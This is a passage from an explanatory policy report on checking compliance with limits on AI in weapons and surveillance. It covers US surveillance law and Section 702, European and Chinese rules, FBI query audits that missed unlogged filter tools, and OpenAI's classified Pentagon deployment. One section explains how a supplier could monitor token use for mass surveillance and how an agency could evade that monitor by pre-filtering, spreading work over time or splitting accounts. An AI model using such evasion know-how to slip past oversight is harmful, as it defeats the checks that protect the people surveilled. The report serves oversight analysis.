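| Size of training runs in declared data centres | Logs, repeated work, devices on or near chips | Needs years of research; until then, mostly staff and close physical access |
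| Safety tests on the model in use | Secure hardware | Needs research, and better tests |
| Human authorisation of each attack | Sealed records | Needs development and trials; covers only registered weapons |
| No secret data centres | Chip sales, intelligence, whistleblowers | Partial now, better with chip tracking |
| Careful human judgement before each attack | Video, time per decision | Would expose only obvious failures |
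| No hidden autonomous mode, or no small targeting models | Tip-offs, signs of testing | Hardly possible |

The wording of a limit can move it up this table. A ban on weapons capable of autonomy requires inspectors to prove that certain software does not exist. Altmann prefers a duty to have an accountable person authorise each attack, which gives inspectors records to examine. The instrument on autonomous weapons that states agreed in November 2026 to draft could require armies to keep such records, even if governments cannot yet agree on who may see them. Altmann also suggests that, as a confidence-building measure before any treaty, states could deposit the hashes with an intermediary they trust. After a disputed attack, a government could release its recording, and the intermediary could confirm that nobody had changed it since the day of the attack.

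## Rules on AI surveillance and how compliance could be checked

Anyone checking whether an agency follows limits on surveillance has to rely mostly on the agency's own records. Unlike an air strike, which leaves wreckage and often witnesses, a database search leaves no trace outside the agency that ran it, and the people whose records came up rarely find out. Rival states and suppliers have little reason to expose each other's surveillance, because most of the harm falls on the people watched.

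### What AI changes

Agencies have long held more records than their staff could read. Suppose one holds files on 10 million people, each about 1,500 words long. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute would need six minutes for one file and a million hours for all of them, or about 500 years of full-time work. Even where the law let analysts open any file, they had time for only a few, so they needed some reason to choose one. A language model would process each file as about 2,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At $1 per million tokens, it could read all the files for $20,000, so the agency would no longer have to choose which ones to read.

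AI also makes it easier to join records from different places. A list of phone locations may contain no names, but a phone that is at one address overnight and another during working hours usually belongs to one identifiable person. A property register and a staff directory can then supply the name. A coalition letter published by the Consumer Federation of America cites research showing that AI can do in seconds what would take an investigator hours. Ordinary software could already match tidy tables, but a language model can also read case notes, messages and social media posts, and write a summary of each person. The model may confuse two people with the same name, and nobody will notice the error if no analyst reads the original records.

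### Lawful mass surveillance in the United States

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of a phone's location history from the phone company. Data brokers gather similar histories from apps and sell them, and American agencies have bought them without a warrant. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, uses the term "data broker loophole" for the government's ability to buy information that it would normally need a warrant to collect. Congress tried in 2015 to stop the bulk collection of Americans' data, but Demand Progress (2026), which campaigns for tighter rules, argues that purchases have let bulk collection continue in even finer detail.

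The Pentagon is one of the buyers of commercially available data. After OpenAI announced its Pentagon contract, a member of the public asked whether it would allow the department to analyse such data at scale. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do this. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* points out that a declassified 2022 government report describes the Pentagon collecting such data. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had bought access to Americans' phone locations with its lawyers' approval.

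Suppose an agency buys records on 10 million people and asks a model to list everyone who has visited both a certain mosque and a certain demonstration. It suspects none of them individually, so this is mass surveillance. Yet government lawyers could defend each step as lawful. The users accepted an app's terms, the app's owner sold the data to a broker, the broker sold it to the agency, and the agency read what it had bought. Anthropic saw this gap in a contract for all lawful uses. An officer who looks up a former partner's messages, on the other hand, breaks the law without carrying out mass surveillance. Neither a rule about legal authority nor a rule about scale would therefore cover both cases on its own.

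Defenders of these purchases can reply that advertisers and foreign governments buy the same data, so a ban would leave American agencies knowing less than their rivals. But government agencies, unlike advertisers, can arrest people. A ban on sales to everyone would address the concern about foreign buyers, though it would also affect many ordinary businesses.

A bill would stop the federal government from buying Americans' data from brokers without a warrant (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren). In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei also proposed closing this loophole, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed Anthropic's court victory in August but complained that Congress had left Americans' privacy to the "whims of private companies" (Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge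 Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*).

The loophole has become part of a larger fight over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their exchanges with Americans. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, the day after the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Collection continued after the lapse. The law allows it for as long as a court's yearly approval is in force (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

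That approval expires on 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the House passed a longer renewal in April, but the Senate refused by 52 votes to 47 to take it up. In November, Senator Mark Warner said the only way to renew the law before the end of the year was to attach it to a larger bill. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* reports that more than two dozen groups asked congressional leaders not to do this, because it would avoid a separate debate on warrants and bought data.

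### Rules in Europe, China and international forums

Several other sets of rules cover parts of AI surveillance.

| Rule | What it limits | Main gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Some uses of biometric data | Systems used only for national security, defence or military purposes | Bans in effect since February 2025 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | AI that threatens human rights, democracy or the rule of law | National security and defence | Open for signature since September 2024; needs five ratifications to take effect |
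| Wassenaar Arrangement | Exports of listed surveillance and hacking products | Most general-purpose AI; each state decides on its own licences | Voluntary; members update the lists by consensus |
| Pall Mall Process | Sale and use of commercial hacking tools | Tools that governments build themselves | Voluntary code for states since April 2025 |
| China's facial recognition measures | Companies and other organisations that process faces | Cameras for public security | In effect since June 2025 |

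The EU AI Act bans companies and public bodies from building facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. It also bans systems that use a person's face or other biometric data to infer their race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, with an exception for sorting lawfully acquired data. A company that breaks these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

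Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except to look for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand, though in an emergency the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours.

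The rules are weaker for searching recorded footage later, so a government may try to present a nearly live search as a later one. In March 2025, Hungary banned the Budapest Pride march and allowed its police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attending was a minor offence, unlike the serious crimes on the EU's list. Civil rights groups argued that this use broke the AI Act, but the Hungarian system compared still images, so it was less clear that the ban on live facial recognition applied.

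The Act's national security exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. If a security service lends its system to the police for a robbery investigation, the Act applies to that use. But if the service itself watches a public square for national security reasons, it doesn't need the approval that the Act would require the police to get. The Act's bans concern biometric data, so they would not stop a language model from reading bought location records.

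Other European law still applies to some of this work. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that governments could not cite national security to avoid EU privacy law when ordering phone companies to keep or hand over data in bulk. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights allowed bulk interception in principle but required independent approval at the start and supervision throughout. These rulings limit how agencies obtain and search data, whether or not they use AI.

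The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its AI convention in 2024. The signatories include the EU, Britain, Japan, Israel and the United States. The convention applies to public authorities and to companies working for them, and gives people a right to challenge decisions that AI made about them. But countries need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it excludes defence. An intelligence agency that uses AI to rank suspects may therefore be exempt.

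Export rules mainly cover equipment for obtaining data. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries keep common lists of military and dual-use goods, and each decides for itself whether to license a sale. In 2013 they added systems that operate hacking software and systems that monitor internet traffic. China and Israel are not members, although Israel follows the lists. Russia is a member and can block changes. Ordinary facial recognition software and language models are generally not on the lists, so companies can often sell a foreign police force the AI it needs without applying for a licence.

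The EU went somewhat further in 2021 by requiring exporters to tell the authorities if they know that an unlisted surveillance product may be intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations. Because this duty depends on what exporters know, some might avoid asking how a product will be used. The United States can also restrict sales to named companies. In October 2019 it restricted sales to Dahua, SenseTime and other Chinese makers of surveillance technology over the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The restrictions made it harder for these companies to buy American parts but did not stop them from selling to police in other countries.

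Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with companies that sell hacking tools, including spyware that takes over phones. More than 20 states endorsed its code of practice in April 2025. Israel, home to several of the best-known makers, was not among them. Under the code, governments may use such tools for lawful purposes but should use them precisely, oversee their use and vet the companies they buy from. A state that ignores the code faces no penalty. The code could still be useful if the endorsing states stopped buying from companies that also supplied abusive governments.

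### Who writes the standards for facial recognition

Technical standards affect which systems governments buy. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, lets companies help write its standards alongside governments. By late 2019, within weeks of the American restrictions on Dahua, Chinese companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom had proposed ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring.

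ITU standards are voluntary, but poorer countries often adopt them as national policy because they lack the staff to write their own. A company that writes a standard around its own products has an advantage when a city asks for bids. Common formats also make it easier to connect cameras and databases from different makers, which helps both traffic departments and secret police. Chinese companies' participation was not unusual, since American and European companies have long shaped standards in their own interest. But the ITU is a body of telecommunications engineers, who have little reason to ask whether the police should be able to search for someone.

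Accuracy tests do not settle that question either. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial recognition algorithms and found that many wrongly matched the faces of some ethnic groups 10 to 100 times as often as those of other groups. A standard that required makers to measure and reduce these differences would protect people from wrongful arrest, but it would also give police a more reliable way to identify everyone at a demonstration.

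China's domestic rules limit companies more than the police. Under measures in effect since June 2025, an organisation that uses facial recognition must generally tell people and get their consent, and it may not make facial recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work. It must register with the authorities once it stores the faces of 100,000 people. It may not install the equipment in places such as hotel rooms and changing rooms, and may install it in public places only where public security requires it, with warning signs. These rules protect people from landlords and shops, but the government decides what public security requires, and no court independent of the Communist Party can overrule it.

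### An audit that found fewer improper searches

The FBI's searches of Section 702 data provide the best public evidence on whether audits can restrain surveillance. An FBI employee may search the data for an American's name, phone number or other identifier only with specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence.

The FBI often broke this rule. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), its employees searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, people arrested during the 2020 protests, and members of Congress. Employees made many of the improper searches with a tool that ran a long list of names under one justification. Reviewers at the Justice Department traced tens of thousands of violations to such lists between 2019 and 2021.

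From 2021, the FBI's software left Section 702 data out of a search unless the employee chose to include it. The FBI later required a lawyer to approve every list of search terms. An April 2024 law extended prior approval to every search for an American, and the FBI had its lawyers handle these requests too. An employee who wants to run such a search must write down the facts that justify it, get approval and enter the approver's name before the system will run it. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division review each search within 180 days and report violations to Congress and to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme in secret.

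In the year after the law passed, these lawyers reviewed about 9,089 searches and found 127 violations, a compliance rate of 98.6%. In 68 cases, the search did not meet the legal standard: 37 had spelling mistakes, 13 lacked filters that would have narrowed them, and 18 lacked enough supporting facts. Most of the other 59 were run without the required approval. Since September 2023, when lawyers had to start approving every list, reviewers have found only two searches from such lists that failed the standard.

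This is a large improvement, and the reviewers could measure it because each search left a record with a reason attached. But the inspector general relied on the Justice Department's legal judgements and did not re-examine individual searches. Several changes came close together, so nobody can say how much each helped. The report covered only one year, and the inspector general would not conclude that the problem was over. The FBI's own audit office had more than a dozen vacancies throughout the review, and its head resigned in April 2025 after learning that the FBI planned to abolish the position.

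The extra checks may also have discouraged some useful searches. The FBI reported nearly three million searches for Americans in 2021 and 57,094 in 2023, according to The Record, though the bureau changed how it counted them in between. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports 5,518 searches in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Some officials told the inspector general they feared that employees were avoiding searches they should run and might miss a threat.

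### Searches that left no record

That same year, the FBI also ran searches for Americans that the audit never reached, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, whose authors want Congress to require warrants. An FBI employee who had opened a foreign target's communications could use an "advanced filter function" to pick from a list of the people in contact with that target and read those people's messages. Picking an American from the list was a search for an American, but the FBI did not treat it as one, so it kept no count, and its employees probably did not get a lawyer's approval or write down their reasons.

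The National Security Division learned of the tool in August 2024, but the FBI did not disable it until early 2025. The division told the court that it lacked the historical data to determine whether the searches were proper. The published totals of 5,518 and 7,413 are therefore incomplete, and the true totals are unknown.

The 98.6% figure covers only searches that the FBI labelled as being for Americans. If employees had also made 1,000 unapproved searches with the filter, counting them would have lowered the rate to about 89%. The 1,000 is an invented number. Nobody outside the FBI knows the real one, and perhaps nobody inside it does. Whether or not anyone intended it, the filter had the same effect as an army leaving attacks off the list it gives to inspectors.

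Shutting down the tool did not solve the problem. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court issued a secret ruling that reportedly found the FBI was using a second, similar filter. The Brennan Center, which also campaigns for warrants, cites press reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA used comparable tools. In an April speech, a senator mentioned reports of a government appeal against the ruling (Congressional Record, 2026).

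The court objected to the filters but approved another year of surveillance, according to a WIRED report reposted in Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. The government's 180-day deadline to review the ruling for publication passed on 13 September, and two senators demanded an explanation by 6 November. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau's searches were "over 99 percent compliant", which may be true of the searches that the FBI logged.

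The court can end, change or limit the government's use of Section 702 if it is dissatisfied with the government's record, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies. But judges usually learn about violations from the government, and they are reluctant to take the drastic step of ending a programme that supplies much of the president's daily intelligence briefing.

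Just Security argues that a warrant requirement would work better than the FBI's layers of internal approval. A judge would see the reasons before the search, and the application would leave a record outside the FBI. The requirement is also more practical now that the number of searches has fallen, because judges could handle several thousand requests a year much more easily than 200,000. Requiring warrants would slow some urgent investigations, though most proposals include exceptions for emergencies. The requirement alone would not have exposed the filter, because employees who did not think they were searching would not have asked for a warrant.

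### Who holds the evidence

| Means of checking | Who sees the evidence | Who can suppress or spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Query logs | The agency's auditors and government lawyers | The agency, if it uses tools that log nothing |
| Supplier's staff with security clearance | Those staff and cleared colleagues | The customer, which controls their access, and the supplier, which wants to keep the contract |
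| Automated classifiers | Whoever runs them | The supplier, by changing the settings, and the customer, by doing the work elsewhere |
| Inspectors general | Their offices and Congress, and sometimes the public | The head of the department and the president |
| Surveillance court | Its judges, and later part of the public | The government, which supplies most of the facts and can delay publication |
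| Export end-use checks | Officials of the exporting country | The buyer and its government |
| Forensic examination of a device | The owner and the laboratory | The attacker, by erasing traces |

An inspector general works inside a department but reports to both the department's head and Congress. The Attorney General can stop an investigation by the Justice Department's inspector general to protect national security, but has to give reasons, which go to Congress. The president can dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17, though not the one at the Justice Department. That month he also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, leaving it with one member.

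In an export end-use check, officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether it has the product and is using it as promised. American officials need the Chinese commerce ministry to arrange their visits in China. Since 2022, Chinese companies have risked trade restrictions if their government delays a check for too long, which gives them a reason to press for the visit. Officials can confirm that a server is in the building named on the licence, but they cannot easily tell whether the police used it to look for a kidnapper or a journalist, because the buyer controls the records of its use.

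Forensic examination is unusual because the evidence belongs to the person under surveillance. A laboratory copies data from a phone and looks for known traces of spyware, such as the names of its programs or of the websites that delivered it. It then compares the times of these traces with those of suspicious messages. In 2021 Amnesty International's laboratory examined 67 phones whose owners it suspected were targets of Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. It found infections on 23 phones and signs of attempted infection on 14 others. Results for the other 30 were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had replaced the phone. Android phones kept fewer of the necessary records than iPhones, so finding no traces on an Android phone was only weak evidence that it had not been infected.

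This kind of evidence can reach a court without the agency's cooperation. WhatsApp detected an attack on about 1,400 of its users in 2019 and sued NSO. A jury awarded it about $168 million in 2025. The judge later reduced the punitive damages, which made up nearly all of the award, to about $4 million, but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. Forensics is much less useful against AI analysis, because a model can read purchased location records without accessing the target's phone, whereas spyware has to run on it.

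### What a count of tokens can reveal

A supplier that runs the model for an agency could look for mass surveillance by measuring how much the agency asks it to read. Reading the 10 million files from the earlier example takes

10,000,000 × 2,000 = 2 × 10^10 tokens.

Suppose another team studies 5,000 suspects in depth, with 200,000 tokens of material on each. That takes

5,000 × 200,000 = 10^9 tokens.

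The bulk search uses 20 times as many tokens as the other team, so an alarm set at 5 × 10^9 tokens would detect the search without flagging that team. The supplier could count the tokens without reading the secret material.

But the agency could first use ordinary database software to search all 10 million files for people who had been near a demonstration. If this produced 5,000 names and the agency gave the model 200,000 tokens on each, the model would process 10^9 tokens, the same number as in the study of suspects. The supplier would see only the model's use and not the earlier search of everyone's records.

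The agency could also spread the full bulk search over 200 days. It would then use 10^8 tokens a day, less than the 1.4 × 10^8 a day that the other team would use if it finished in a week. A supplier could detect this by adding up use over a longer period, unless the agency divided the work among several accounts or models. Some harmless work, such as translating a captured foreign archive, might use 2 × 10^10 tokens and set off the alarm.

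A count also doesn't show whether the surveillance had legal authority. The total for the team studying 5,000 suspects would be the same whether it had a court order for each of them or for none. To check this, a reviewer would have to match each person in the model's records to an order or a written justification, much as the Justice Department's lawyers do with FBI searches, but the supplier rarely has those documents.

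### OpenAI's classified deployment

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. The company says it runs the models only in the cloud, keeps control of the safety software around them and has security-cleared staff "in the loop". It says these measures will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon does not cross its red lines, one of which is mass domestic surveillance.

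If this description is accurate, OpenAI can see more than Anthropic, which could not see the Pentagon's prompts. A supplier that runs its own classifiers could notice a request to profile thousands of protesters, and one that hosts the model could cut off access. This evidence partly meets the definition of verification because the Pentagon does not completely control it.

The cloud-only rule does more to keep the model out of drones than to prevent surveillance, because an agency would normally analyse millions of records in a data centre anyway. The classifiers can check what the Pentagon sends to the model, but not the searches the Pentagon runs first with ordinary software. They also can't determine from a list of locations whether the Pentagon bought it, got it with a warrant or intercepted it abroad. The Intercept notes that OpenAI has not explained what its "safety stack" consists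 of, so outsiders can't judge how often it would miss a violation.

Unlike a classifier, staff with security clearances could ask questions. But OpenAI's engineers will see only the projects they work on, and the Pentagon has nearly 800,000 civilian employees and more than two million service members. An engineer who discovered a violation could tell cleared colleagues, an inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress, but telling a newspaper could be a crime. The Pentagon could also stop inviting the engineer to meetings.

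OpenAI promised less in its later statements than in its first. In February it said it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. In a letter to Amnesty International in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that if it found such activity, it would "work with the Department to remediate". The two answers are compatible, since most companies would try to fix a problem before giving up a large customer. But a private remedy would not inform the people who had been under surveillance. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI also accepts that its visibility may "appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings, and calls for audit logs and misuse classifiers only "where the risk warrants".

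Under the same principles, the company will not support "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring of people at home, or the use of AI to infer people's sensitive traits in order to disadvantage them. The ban on retaliating against people for exercising their rights would cover many searches for protesters. But a programme that reads purchased records on 10 million people could have written authorisation and some constraints, so the principles might allow it. The contract's ban on deliberate surveillance with purchased data seems stricter on this point.

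In March, OpenAI added what may be the easiest of its limits to check. It said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. A supplier can enforce this limit by checking whether an agency has an account, without judging anyone's intentions. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe the provision was in the contract. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic helps fund. OpenAI could show whether he is right by publishing the clause, but it had released only excerpts when The Intercept asked for the full wording.

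In August OpenAI wrote that it "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it". Its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) offers public oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. OpenAI also plans to test tools that would show authorised reviewers what information went into an AI-assisted decision and what the model produced. The reviewers, not OpenAI, would keep the evidence. This is better than relying on the supplier for oversight, because an inspector general can demand legal documents that a supplier never sees. However, the sum is small, and some reviewers would depend on the company whose products they were examining.

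An inspector general who received the classifiers' alerts directly could compare them with the agency's search logs and court orders. The Pentagon and its supplier could not then keep an alert to themselves. The inspector would also need a complete list of the tools that could search the data, since the audit missed the FBI's filter because it was not on such a list.
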